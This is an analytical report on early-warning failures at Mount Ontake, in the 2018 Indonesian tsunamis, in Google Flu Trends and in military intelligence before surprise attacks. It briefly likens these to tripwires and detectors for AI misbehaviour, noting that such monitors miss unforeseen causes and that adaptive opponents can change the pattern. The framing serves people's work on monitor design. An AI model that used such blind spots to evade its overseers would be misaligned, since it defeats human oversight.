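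The Tokyo High Court upheld the dismissal on 21 October 2024 and reversed the finding of a breach. It held that a decision about the alert level was unlawful only if it was so unreasonable that it went beyond the officials' discretion. The High Court struck out the district court's remark that officials had considered the possible deformation for 15 to 20 minutes, and held that the length of a discussion did not matter in itself.

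The families argued that officials had given too much weight to past cases. Once the count reached 50, they said, a higher number did not make an eruption more likely, so comparing 85 with 164 had no scientific basis. One expert witness agreed about the number but did not explain why. The court could not tell whether volcanologists held this view before the eruption or formed it afterwards. It also found that too little was known about Ontake in 2014 for officials to rely only on evidence with firm theoretical or statistical support, so they could reasonably consult earlier eruptions.

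This is a fair defence of the officials, who had to decide with the records they had, but it supports the comparison less well, because having little evidence about Ontake was also a reason to doubt that the next eruption would resemble the last. The court gave little weight to its still being hiking season because it considered that the alert level should depend mainly on how likely an eruption was. It also rejected the claim against Nagano Prefecture, which had left two seismometers broken, one of them at the summit. The families appealed, and the case was before the Supreme Court in September 2025, according to Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial*.

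### How the agency changed the criteria

After the eruption, the agency deleted the note that had described the criteria as a guide. Officials must now raise the alert to level 2 if any one of the listed signs appears, so they can no longer dismiss a high earthquake count just because the other signs are absent. The agency also replaced the label "normal" at level 1 with a reminder that the volcano is active.

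The current commentary includes several lessons from 2014. According to it, Ontake has tended to erupt when its earthquakes seemed to be dying down, so a falling count does not mean the danger has passed. Slight swelling now leads to level 2 if earthquakes or tremor have also increased, even when neither reaches its own threshold. Clear swelling leads to level 3, because an eruption may be imminent. That rule could have given little warning in 2014, when the clear swelling began only minutes before the eruption. Yamaoka and colleagues suggest that warnings at such short notice may have to be issued automatically and reach people directly through sirens or mobile phones.

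The agency applied the new rules on 23 February 2022, when earthquakes increased beneath the summit and instruments recorded tremor and a change in tilt. It raised the alert to level 2 that day. No eruption followed, and the agency lowered the alert in June. Because it had acted on an uncertain sign, hikers lost access to the area around the crater for four months.

Unrest returned in the winter of 2024–25. From about December the volcano had between a few and 30 earthquakes a day, too few to meet the old threshold, and on 21 January 2025 it produced tremor with a change in tilt. No eruption followed, but the Japan Meteorological Agency believes that much the same thing happened underground as in 2014. If so, the episode was a near miss, and a level 2 alert would not have been a false alarm. In May 2025, the agency added a second earthquake criterion, 100 or more in ten days, to catch such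 slow increases.

The thresholds still come largely from past episodes. The agency kept 50 earthquakes a day because the unrest before the eruptions of 1991, 2007 and 2014 had reached that number, and it based the new criterion on the latest unrest. But it also watches for increases in steam and volcanic gas because they have preceded eruptions elsewhere, although nobody has recorded them before an eruption of Ontake. Officials may also change the level when they see something in the data that has never happened at Ontake.

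## The 2018 Sunda Strait tsunami and a warning system triggered by earthquakes

On the night of 22 December 2018, part of the volcano Anak Krakatau slid into the Sunda Strait, between Java and Sumatra, and sent waves towards both coasts. More than 400 people died. Indonesia's tsunami warning system relied on strong earthquakes to start a warning, and no strong earthquake had occurred. The officials responsible for warnings therefore had almost no evidence to assess, unlike those at Mount Ontake, who had the earthquake count but gave it too little weight.

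### From an earthquake to a warning

Indonesia built its system after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. The Meteorology, Climatology and Geophysics Agency (BMKG) has run it since November 2008. BMKG's *Strengthening Tsunami Early Warning in Indonesia Through Offshore Observations and EEWS Integration* (2025) and Haryanto, in *Indonesia's Tsunami Early Warning and Mitigation Efforts*, describe how it works today:

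1. Seismometers detect the shaking, and software calculates the earthquake's time, place, depth and magnitude. The tsunami procedure has magnitude thresholds of 5, 6.5 and 8 for three different areas.
2. A second program compares the earthquake with about 22,000 simulated tsunamis or runs a new simulation, which gives the likely height and arrival time of the waves.
3. BMKG sends out a "watch" for waves of up to 0.5 m, an "advisory" for 0.5–3 m or a "warning" for anything higher.
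4. Tide gauges and other instruments measure the sea, and BMKG updates or ends the alert.

The first message took about five minutes in 2018 and now takes less than three. Sea-level readings came last in this sequence. PreventionWeb's *Anak Krakatau volcano emergency tsunami early warning system* notes that in 2018 the system had no mechanism to start a warning from sea level or the state of a volcano.

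Triggering warnings on earthquakes was a reasonable design. Lauterjung and Spahn, who had both worked on the German-Indonesian project behind the system, write in *Tsunami hazard and its challenges for preparedness* (2019) that strong earthquakes directly cause 90% of Indonesia's tsunamis. Instruments on land can detect a strong earthquake from far away within minutes, but a landslide usually produces no strong seismic signal. To detect landslides in time, Indonesia would have needed dense networks of instruments near every slope that might fail. Lauterjung and Spahn knew of no operational system that could have coped with the Sunda Strait tsunami.

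But the 90% figure is for the whole country, and the strait has a different history. Kompas' *Krakatau Early Warning* (2018) gives causes for six of 19 tsunamis in a historical catalogue. Krakatau or Anak Krakatau caused those of 416, 1883 and 1928, and earthquakes were linked to those of 1722, 1852 and 1958. Six cases are too few for a reliable ratio. But if half of the strait's tsunamis do start without an earthquake, then about half of the tsunami risk there remains even when a perfect detector registers no earthquake, compared with about a tenth nationally. More of the risk remains while the volcano is erupting strongly.

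### The night of 22 December

Anak Krakatau emerged from the sea in about 1928, where the eruption of 1883 had destroyed most of Krakatau. Walter, Haghshenas Haghighi and colleagues (2019) reconstructed the 2018 collapse in *Complex hazard cascade culminating in the Anak Krakatau sector collapse*. The volcano had been erupting since 30 June when its south-western flank gave way at 8:56 p.m. on 22 December. The island lost at least 0.1 cubic kilometres of material, and its height fell from 320 to 120 m.

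The collapse shook the ground, but slowly. Seismic networks usually locate earthquakes from rapid vibrations, and by that measure the collapse had a magnitude of only about 3, although its slow waves matched a magnitude of 5.3. *A Ghost Tsunami without warning*, TheScienceBreaker's summary of research by Ye and colleagues, explains that a standard analysis of the slow waves could have identified a landslide within 15 minutes. The region's networks were not set up to use the analysis this way.

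The first waves reached the coast of Java after 31 minutes and the port of Panjang on Sumatra after 57. Karyono (2022), in *InaTEWS*, lists readings from four tide gauges, starting with 0.9 m at Serang at 9:27 p.m. In some places the water ran more than 10 m up the shore. The government at first called it an extreme tidal wave. BMKG confirmed the tsunami about an hour and a half after it happened, once staff had checked the tide-gauge records by hand on another agency's website.

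Many residents had the same expectation as the system's designers. Wicaksono, Desportes and Sopaheluwakan (2024), in *Disaster cultures and the Indonesia Tsunami Early Warning System*, interviewed 72 residents and officials in and around Labuan, one of the worst-hit districts. Every resident said that before 2018 they had thought that tsunamis followed earthquakes, because television had taught them so. Some families still told stories of 1883, and a few place names recorded how far the sea had come, but the 2004 disaster, caused by an earthquake, shaped the official teaching. The interviews took place more than four years after the 2018 tsunami, so hindsight may have made some answers more definite.

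Responsibility was also split between two agencies, and neither planned for a tsunami caused by the volcano. BMKG issued tsunami warnings but designed them around earthquakes. The Volcanology Agency monitored Anak Krakatau but considered only hazards such as ash, lava and flying rocks within 5 km. It kept the volcano at alert level II because, its observers told Wicaksono and colleagues, the island was far from any community and nobody needed to evacuate.

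### What people could have known and when

Scientists had described this danger six years earlier. In *Tsunami hazard related to a flank collapse of Anak Krakatau Volcano* (2012), Giachetti, Paris and colleagues simulated a collapse of 0.28 cubic kilometres towards the south-west, the direction the flank fell in 2018. The first simulated wave was 43 m high and reached the nearest islands in under a minute. The simulated waves took about 30 minutes to reach the shore, about as long as the real ones took, according to the Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Child of Krakatoa Awakes*.

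Giachetti and colleagues based their scenario on the volcano's structure. Anak Krakatau stood partly on the steep wall of the 1883 crater and was growing on the side facing the drop, so they could see that it was unstable without a record of earlier warning signs. Even so, the study came about partly by chance. In The Conversation's *Why the child of Krakatau volcano is still dangerous*, Giachetti recalls that he had been working on the 1883 tsunamis and changed subject because his fellowship was running out.

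Walter and colleagues found further signs in the months before the collapse. From the end of June, the volcano gave off about 100 times as much heat as its average since 2000. Satellite radar showed the south-western flank moving towards the sea by about 4 mm a month from January, and by about 10 mm a month once the eruption began. New deposits added about 54 million tonnes. A small earthquake or explosion about two minutes before the collapse may have triggered it.

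Any of these signals would have been hard to turn into a warning for a particular night. The heat readings were available almost at once, but they showed only that the volcano was erupting, which everyone could see. Researchers had noticed the flank moving in data from more than ten years earlier but had not taken it for the start of a collapse, and nobody was monitoring it systematically in 2018. The eruption had also been weakening since October. An evacuation of the coast that began when the flank sped up in late June would have had to last almost six months, and more than 20 million people live within 100 km of the volcano. The last small shock came too late and did not stand out. Walter and colleagues write that the signals can be called precursory in hindsight, but that none was conclusive on its own at the time.

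People could have prepared for the general hazard without knowing the date of the collapse, a point that *Hard Lessons of the 2018 Indonesian Tsunamis* (Titov, 2021) makes about the 2012 simulation. Officials could have taught residents that a tsunami can come without an earthquake, installed sea-level alarms near the volcano and restricted beach events during the eruption, such as the rock concert held in a hall on the beach on the night of the collapse.

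### Palu, where the earthquake was detected

Three months earlier, Indonesia had suffered a tsunami that did begin with a strong earthquake. A magnitude 7.5 shock struck near the city of Palu, on the island of Sulawesi, at 6:02 p.m. on 28 September 2018. BMKG sent its first message at 6:07, giving Palu the middle alert level. But the waves reached the shores of Palu's narrow bay in less than five minutes, and Lauterjung and Spahn say the message did not reach residents in the most dangerous areas. The tsunami killed about 1,252 people, according to the *Summary Statement from the International Symposium on Lessons Learnt*, published by UNESCO's oceanographic commission (IOC).

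Tsunami experts also did not much fear this kind of earthquake. Most large tsunamis start where one plate dives under another and the sea floor jumps up or down. Palu lies on a strike-slip fault, whose two sides slide past each other horizontally and so usually lift little water. Titov writes that tsunami warning algorithms mostly ignored such earthquakes. Yet in 1994 a strike-slip earthquake in a similarly enclosed passage at Mindoro, in the Philippines, had caused a tsunami that killed 62 people. Researchers still disagree about how much of the Palu tsunami came from the fault and how much from landslides on the bay's steep sides.

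Measuring the sea did not help either. At 6:27 p.m. the gauge at Mamuju accurately recorded a wave of about 6 cm, but it was outside the bay and did not measure the waves that struck Palu. BMKG relied on that reading when it issued its final bulletin at 6:36, after those waves had struck.

### Sensing the cause or sensing the effect

An earthquake detector senses a possible cause of a tsunami, while a sea-level gauge senses the tsunami itself. Designers of any tripwire, including those for AI, face the same choice. Detecting a cause gives people more time, but it works only for causes the designers have thought of, and it produces false alarms because many strong earthquakes do not create dangerous waves. A gauge can detect a tsunami caused by an earthquake, a landslide or something nobody has considered, but only once the wave reaches it.

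The time left for escape is the wave's travel time minus the time needed to detect it and send a warning. The table applies this to the 2018 collapse, with five minutes allowed for checking a signal and sending the warning. Simulations suggest that sensors on the small islands around Anak Krakatau would trigger two to four minutes after such a collapse, so the first row uses three minutes for detection.

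| What people monitor | Detection after the collapse | Time left at the first coastal towns | Time left at Panjang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level beside the volcano | 3 minutes | 23 minutes | 49 minutes |
| Slow seismic waves | 15 minutes | 11 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Sea level at the nearest coast | 31 minutes | None | 21 minutes |

TheScienceBreaker's summary suggests that people could ideally clear the beaches in 10 to 15 minutes. A warning from a gauge on the mainland would therefore have come too late for the first towns but could still have helped Panjang. Detecting the wave near its source would have been faster than seismic analysis, but it requires knowing where to put the sensor. At Palu, checking and sending a warning would have taken five minutes, which was all the time available. Only the shaking could have warned people early enough there, so the lesson that a tsunami follows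 an earthquake was useful in Palu, even though it was dangerous on the Sunda Strait.

Arrival times that researchers later published suggest that a buoy right next to Anak Krakatau could have given more than minimal warning, provided that the alarm was automatic and reached people on the beach. David Rothery, a planetary geoscientist at the Open University, told AFP (2018) that even a buoy there would have given minimal warning, but he said this before those times were published. Countries normally place tsunami buoys along plate boundaries to detect waves from earthquakes, so a working network of the usual kind might not have helped much, although some reports blamed Indonesia's lack of working buoys.

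### What Indonesia has changed

BMKG now monitors the strait for tsunamis that start without an earthquake. Its new system, InaTNT, collects readings from tide gauges, buoys, coastal radar and cheaper sea-level sensors. The software divides the average signal over a short recent period by the average over a longer one. The ratio rises if the sea changes suddenly, and an alarm sounds in the control room when it passes a set threshold. Staff then check whether the change is a tsunami. BMKG calls the results of simulated tests promising, but its examples are Palu and Krakatau, the two tsunamis that showed the need for the system.

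Changes on the coast have been slower. In early 2023, Wicaksono and colleagues found that the volcano's observation post had begun reporting major changes directly to BMKG and the local disaster agency, instead of only to its own head office. But the local agency still had no agreed procedure for tsunami warnings, and preparedness work still left out tsunamis without earthquakes. Residents near the siren in one village knew that it would sound only for a tsunami caused by an earthquake.

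Sensors also need upkeep. *Tide gauge details IDSL-301*, a status page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), shows no reading from a sensor on Sebesi Island, north of the volcano, for the 439 days after 31 March 2025. The sensor may have been reporting to another server, but anyone who waits only for an alarm can mistake a broken gauge for a calm sea.

Anak Krakatau erupted strongly again in September 2026. The volcanology agency said that the cone, regrown since 2018, could not yet cause a tsunami, according to CNN Indonesia's *PVMBG* (2026). This time BMKG also monitored the water, and Antara News' *No tsunami anomalies detected after Anak Krakatau's eruption* (2026) reports that 20 gauges and two radar sites showed nothing abnormal on 8 September. It also reports that BMKG put the probability of a tsunami below 50%, which is weak reassurance. Saputra (2026), in *Anak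 Krakatau doesn't need an earthquake to kill*, complained that the sirens still depended on an earthquake to trigger them. Normal readings showed that no wave had reached the instruments, but not whether the flank would hold for another hour.

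## Google Flu Trends and the influenza pandemic of 2009

The designers of Indonesia's tsunami warning system chose earthquakes as the trigger themselves. Google's engineers had a computer choose the signals for Google Flu Trends, which launched in November 2008 and estimated flu levels in the United States from Americans' Google searches. The computer picked search terms whose use had risen and fallen with flu in past seasons. Within six months of the launch, a new strain of the virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", began to spread, and Flu Trends failed to register the first wave of the pandemic.

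### How the computer chose the search terms

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects reports from doctors on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. In 2008 these figures came out one to two weeks late, and Google wanted to estimate them within about a day. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe the method:

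1. The engineers took the 50 million most common searches in the United States and worked out each one's weekly share of all searches from 2003 onwards.
2. They tested every search separately to see how closely its frequency had matched CDC's figures in nine regions over 128 weeks.
3. They ranked the searches and added together the best 45, because that number gave the closest match to weeks held back from the fitting.
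4. They fitted a single equation that turned the total into an estimate of doctors' visits:

logit(*P*) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(*Q*)

Here *P* is the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, *Q* is the combined share of the 45 searches, and logit(*x*) is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*).

The computer scored searches only by how closely they tracked CDC's flu figures, so searches unrelated to flu could score well. "High school basketball" was in the top 100 because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, and "oscar nominations" ranked 81st. The final 45 searches all appeared related to illness.

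The engineers then tested the model on 42 weeks of data from 2007–08 that they had not used before. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step. But those weeks came from another ordinary flu season, so a search term that followed winter could pass the test as easily as one that followed flu. The engineers had also fitted the model without data from outside the flu season, because CDC had supplied no figures for those months, but Flu Trends still produced estimates for them.

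Ginsberg and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how people would search in a pandemic. Sick people might use the same terms as before, or healthy people might search out of alarm and push the estimates too high.

### The first wave

In spring 2009, Flu Trends' estimates were far too low. In late April, the technology news site eWeek reported that Flu Trends showed "low" activity even in California and Texas, where the new strain had appeared. Google's *Experimental Flu Trends for Mexico* (2009), a blog post of 29 April, described the American estimates as "still generally low as would be expected" with so few confirmed cases. That week, visits to doctors for flu-like illness jumped across much of the United States.

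Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the model had missed the spring 2009 wave completely. They added up how far each week's figure exceeded the normal level for the time of year. Nationally, the excess was 10.3 percentage points in CDC's data and 0.3 in Google's. In New York City, where the wave was worse than any other epidemic of the decade, flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in the peak week. The highest Flu Trends estimate for New York State that spring was 1.4%.

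Staff at Google and CDC had already published their own assessment, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011). The table shows its results for the original model and for the one that replaced it in September 2009. The errors are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large misses extra weight, in percentage points of doctors' visits.

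| Period | Original model: correlation | Original model: error | Updated model: correlation | Updated model: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic, 2003 to March 2009 | 0.906 | 0.6 | 0.942 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 | 0.945 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 | 0.985 | 0.7 |

Cook and colleagues concluded that both models performed well overall, though the original did not in the first wave. Olson and colleagues objected that correlation is the wrong test. It measures whether two series move together, not how far apart they are. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* that estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15.

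Correlation can be high even when the error is large. In the second wave, the original model's estimates had a correlation above 0.9, but their error was almost four times as large as before the pandemic. Correlation also depends heavily on which weeks are included. For the first wave, Olson and colleagues found a national correlation of about 0.95, while Cook and colleagues found the 0.29 shown in the table. Cook and colleagues had started counting four weeks earlier and left out two weeks around the start of May because of the intense news coverage.

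Laboratories had already identified the virus, so the miss did not hide the pandemic. But public health officials then needed to know how many people were falling ill and where, and Flu Trends was badly wrong about both.

### Why the searches stopped tracking flu

Few of the searches in the original model were directly about flu. Cook and colleagues found that 48% of its search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, and their symptoms. Another 40% concerned antibiotics, cold remedies and related diseases such as strep throat, and only 8% concerned flu symptoms. This mix hardly matters in an ordinary winter, because all these searches rise together.

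In 2009, the search "symptoms of flu" continued to match the CDC's figures closely, while "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below the level implied by their past relationship with those figures. The engineers had added all 45 searches together before fitting the equation, so each counted in proportion to its popularity. The searches that still matched the figures were too small a share of the total to offset the ones that fell.

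Katsikopoulos and colleagues blame the training data, in which flu was always high in winter and low in summer. Cook and colleagues also think the season mattered, since people may describe the same illness differently in summer. They also suggest that people searched less about complications in this pandemic, and that in its first weeks people went to the doctor more readily with mild illness, which would have raised the CDC's figures without more people being ill.

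The last of these cannot explain everything, because the original model also underestimated the autumn wave, when people had become slower to see a doctor. The effects of the season and the new virus are harder to separate, since the second wave peaked in October, at least two months earlier than most flu seasons. Either way, a relationship that had held for five years failed when conditions changed, and the same can happen to detectors trained on known AI misbehaviour.

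### The repair and the winter of 2012–13

On 24 September 2009, Google replaced the model with one fitted to the original data plus the first months of the pandemic. The new model used about 160 search queries, and queries about flu symptoms now made up 69% of the search volume. Google still left out "swine flu". Google's *Flu Trends comes to Europe* (2009) explains that people were more likely to type it because of the headlines than because they were ill.

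The new model's near-perfect match to the first wave is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the engineers had used that wave to build it. The autumn wave was a better test, and the model did well nationally, registering 74% of the excess illness by Olson and colleagues' measure. In New York City, however, it placed the autumn peak three weeks too early, and even its retrospective estimates captured only 28% of the spring wave there.

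In the winter of 2012–13, Flu Trends put the start of the epidemic eight weeks too early. For the week of 13 January, it estimated that 10.56% of doctors' visits were for flu-like illness, when CDC's figure was 4.52%. By its estimates, the flu season was by far the worst in more than a decade, while CDC rated it moderately severe. The correlation between its estimates and CDC's figures was again about 0.95.

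In *Google Disease Trends*, Google engineers Copeland, Romano and colleagues suggest that the error came from heavy news coverage of the flu season, which led worried people to search even though they were well. Flu Trends had a filter for such surges, but its designers had based it on past surges, most of which lasted three to seven days. This one lasted all season, and the filter did not remove it.

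Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the overestimates. The estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, including by about 65% in the first week of 2012, before the heavy coverage. Coverage of swine flu in 2009 had probably been just as intense, yet the updated model did fairly well that autumn. They suspect that Google partly caused the errors itself by making changes to improve its search engine.

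### Did the repair help cause the next failure?

The repair probably made the model more sensitive to news. After the first failure, the engineers gave less weight to searches about complications, whose volume had been too low, and relied more on searches about flu. The word "flu" appeared in 14% of the original model's searches and 72% of the new one's. Healthy people who have just read about an epidemic are more likely to look up flu symptoms than bronchitis. The new model also drew on a quarter as much search volume, so a surge in a few terms could move it further. Olson and colleagues write that the revised model seemed prone to bias in the opposite direction.

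Some evidence also suggests that the repair was not solely to blame. The model did well nationally in 2010–11, and if Lazer and colleagues are right about the search engine, a model with different terms might have drifted too. Google had also stopped refitting the model. Cook and colleagues had said that the company would update it every year, but Copeland and colleagues report that Google skipped the updates because the 2009 version had performed well.

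Copeland and colleagues asked whether the 2009 update had unforeseen side effects, but their comparisons do not settle this. When they refitted the same model to data from 2003 to 2012, its estimate for the week of 13 January fell from 10.56% to 8.21%, which removed about two-fifths of the overestimate. A different statistical method, which gave each search its own weight, brought the estimate down to 5.82%. This suggests that adding the searches together was a serious weakness, which the original model shared. Running the 2008 model on the searches of 2012–13 would have been a more direct test, but they did not report doing so.

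Google's next revision followed the same pattern. According to eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, the engineers used the 2012–13 peak to adjust the model for the following winter. They also reduced the influence of searches that rose with news coverage. Lazer and colleagues found that the errors shrank, but the estimated peak for 2013–14 was still about 30% too high. They warned that the new adjustment could cause trouble when flu and news coverage were both high. A pandemic would bring both, so a revision designed for 2013 could have brought back the underestimates of 2009. Google revised the model once more in 2014 and closed the public service in 2015, before the model could be tested in another pandemic.

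### Frequent updates and clinical data

Despite these failures, search data and refitting can still be useful. Zhang (2022) built a search model that was refitted continually as new CDC figures arrived. In the first wave of 2009, its correlation with those figures was 0.828, compared with 0.290 for Google's original model. From September 2009 to January 2013, its average error was 12.1%, compared with 30.7% for Google's updated model. Zhang had the advantage of knowing about Google's failures, but the result suggests that stopping after one refit did more harm than refitting itself.

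Katsikopoulos and colleagues tested a much simpler rule, which predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's. From 2007 to 2015, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. The average error for Flu Trends was also 0.38 points in the period after the 2009 repair.

Castle (2021) argues in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* that the rule does well because it adapts quickly, and that complex models can be built to do the same. If the average level of flu suddenly moves from *μ* to *μ*\*, a model fitted to the old average will be wrong by about *μ*\* − *μ* every week until somebody refits it, while the simple rule makes that error only once. But the rule is always a week behind, which is a serious fault when an epidemic is growing exponentially. It can never give early warning, because it shows a rise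 only after doctors have reported one.

Search data can provide early estimates of flu levels if clinical data are used to correct them. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) combined each new Flu Trends estimate with the estimates and CDC figures from the previous three weeks. If the earlier estimates had been twice the CDC figures, the program could learn to lower the new estimate. This reduced the mean squared error by 44% in four ordinary seasons and by 80% in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than CDC's first figures and came a week earlier. They also improved forecasts for one to four weeks ahead in every season studied and in all but two regions.

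This is good evidence that Google could have avoided the worst errors of 2012–13, but weaker evidence about a pandemic like that of 2009. Kandula and Shaman tested their forecasts on the seasons from 2010–11 to 2014–15, which included no pandemic, and left out the weeks from late spring to early autumn because flu is normally rare then. The first wave of 2009 fell mostly in those months. New York City's count of emergency department visits did show that wave and was available within about a day, as quickly as Flu Trends.

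## Military indicator lists and opponents who change the pattern

A military opponent can learn or guess which indicators the other side is watching and prepare an attack differently, unlike the influenza virus, which could not respond to Google's choice of search terms. Even without deception, attacks are harder to foresee at short notice than most people expect.

### Signs that fade before an attack

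In *Strategic Warning*, Grabo argues from long experience that the signs of an attack often become less clear as the attack gets closer. The most visible preparations are large movements of troops and supplies, which begin weeks or months ahead. Once these are complete, the commander can attack more or less at will. The remaining steps, such as holding staff conferences, issuing ammunition and giving the final orders, produce little that an outsider can see.

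Even the attacker cannot be certain of the date of an attack. Grabo cites research by Barton Whaley on 162 planned attack dates, which found that commanders kept to about 51% of them, postponed 44% and brought 5% forward. Weather and administrative problems were the most common reasons for delay. An analyst who relied on the enemy's timetable would therefore have been wrong about the day almost half the time.

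The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 shows how a delay can mislead people who have read the signs correctly. Some Soviet units were at the border in May, and the main deployments were largely complete by 1 August. American intelligence then reached its firmest judgement, that the forces were ready to invade if Moscow thought it necessary. But the Soviet leaders made a shaky political agreement with Czechoslovakia instead, and American assessments began to stress the danger less while more troops were moving into Poland.

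The invasion began on the night of 20 August, a Tuesday. This slightly surprised some analysts, who had come to expect Soviet operations on Sundays because the Soviet Union had crushed the Hungarian revolt and closed the Berlin border on Sundays. Those two cases were weak evidence of a pattern, and Whaley found that communist states had chosen a Sunday for only about a quarter of the operations he studied.

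Grabo thought the more serious mistake was to wait for a final, unmistakable sign. In her view, the collection system had performed outstandingly, and the danger was no smaller in mid-August than two weeks earlier. Analysts reported that the Soviet Union could invade but put off judging whether it would, apparently because they expected better evidence if an invasion was imminent, although past wars gave them little reason to expect it.

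### October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, put much of the blame on what intelligence officers called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at its main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

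This belief combined an opponent's doctrine with the lesson of a recent war, two of the sources of indicators that Grabo described. Israeli air strikes had decided the 1967 war within hours, and Egypt's Soviet-based doctrine called for bombing the enemy's air force first. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, monitored Egyptian airfields for signs of such a campaign. But Egyptian planners had decided that they would lose too many aircraft if they bombed Israel's airfields. They planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal instead, and Egypt had been acquiring anti-aircraft and anti-tank missiles from the Soviet Union since late 1972.

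Under the conception, Israeli analysts treated one plausible route to war as a condition for any war. As long as Egypt lacked the aircraft, they could interpret every other sign as something less than preparation for an attack.

An alert that spring may have added to their confidence. In the usual account, reports in April and May 1973 pointed to an Egyptian attack, and Israel's chief of staff took expensive precautions although Zeira judged war unlikely. No war came, so Zeira appeared to be right, and Israel's leaders were less willing to pay for another mobilisation in October.

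*The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* disputes this account, using minutes of government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent that spring, took precautions for the medium and long term, and called up reserves for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. It attributes the excitement to the collapse of the conception itself. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune has also published an argument that documents from the period contradict the Agranat Commission's emphasis on the conception. If these critics are right, the spring alert was not the false alarm that many Israelis remembered, and officials already had reason to doubt the belief that reassured them in October.

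There is better evidence that earlier exercises affected how people read the October build-up. Egypt had held yearly exercises near the canal since the late 1960s, which Copple says were partly meant to get Israel used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war, Egypt announced a call-up of reservists for the latest exercise, and on 4 October it let Israel learn that 20,000 of them had gone home. Israel had used a similar trick in 1967, when it sent several thousand soldiers on leave for the weekend before its own surprise attack.

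Israel's intelligence chiefs took the Egyptian build-up for annual manoeuvres and the Syrian one for a defensive measure, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report; Many See Elazar As Scapegoat*. American analysts made the same mistake. Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* recounts that an intern briefed the CIA on 4 October, but the agency was sceptical of her conclusions. Its Middle East expert thought Egypt was holding exercises, as it had in the previous two years. Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes a declassified American post-mortem that called the official conclusions "simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

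Israeli military intelligence concluded that war was imminent only at 4:30 a.m. on the day of the attack. It expected the attack at 6 p.m., but the fighting began at 2 p.m. Israel had counted on having 48 hours to call up its reserves but got less than ten.

### 7 October 2023

Fifty years later, attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, crossed into southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostage. Most public information about the warning signs comes from investigations by the army and Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence agency, into their own conduct. Yonatan (2026) reports in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry three years after the attack.

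The timeline below draws on The JC's *First Israeli report into Oct 7 published* for the first entry, Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) for what Shin Bet did, and Israel National News for the army's 3:30 a.m. discussion.

| Time | What Israeli officials saw or did |
|---|---|
| About 9 p.m., 6 October | First signs, including preparations for rocket fire and Hamas members entering tunnels |
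| 1:00 a.m. | Shin Bet reported emergency preparations by Hamas, but also signs of restraint |
| 3:03 a.m. | Shin Bet warned other agencies that active phone networks in several Hamas brigades could point to an attack |
| 3:30 a.m. | The head of Southern Command raised the possibility of a surprise raid |
| 4:30 a.m. | Shin Bet's chief briefed his deputies, and the agency sent a team south |
| About 6:30 a.m. | The attack began |

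Hamas activated 45 Israeli SIM cards for its phone networks between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Shin Bet dismissed this because it had seen a similar number at the same time the year before. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) agrees that earlier activations had turned out to be exercises but says that far more cards were active this time, over a wider area. If Shin Bet is right, officials gave too much weight to a fair comparison, but if Israel Hayom is right, they also ignored an increase in the number and spread of active cards.

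They treated the other signs in much the same way. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* summarises the army's investigation, which found that officers had a plausible explanation for each of five signs, usually that something similar had happened before without an attack. They also thought Hamas might be taking precautions because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas leaders. The signs together did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert.

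Officials who explain signs one at a time can underestimate the chance of an attack. As a rough example, suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and each of five signs is three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. One sign raises the chance to about 3 in 10,000. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the chance to about 2.4%. The real signs were not independent, because a single exercise could have produced several of them, so the true increase would have been smaller. But the army's investigators thought an alert would probably have followed if one authority had seen all the information.

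Quiet at the border also reassured people. Violent protests had taken place there on Fridays that summer, but Friday 6 October was unusually quiet. One duty intelligence officer said he had nothing to put in his daily report, and some commanders took the opportunity to go home. If Hamas was more likely to keep the border quiet before an attack than on an ordinary Friday, the quiet was a reason for more concern, though nobody could have known that from earlier Fridays.

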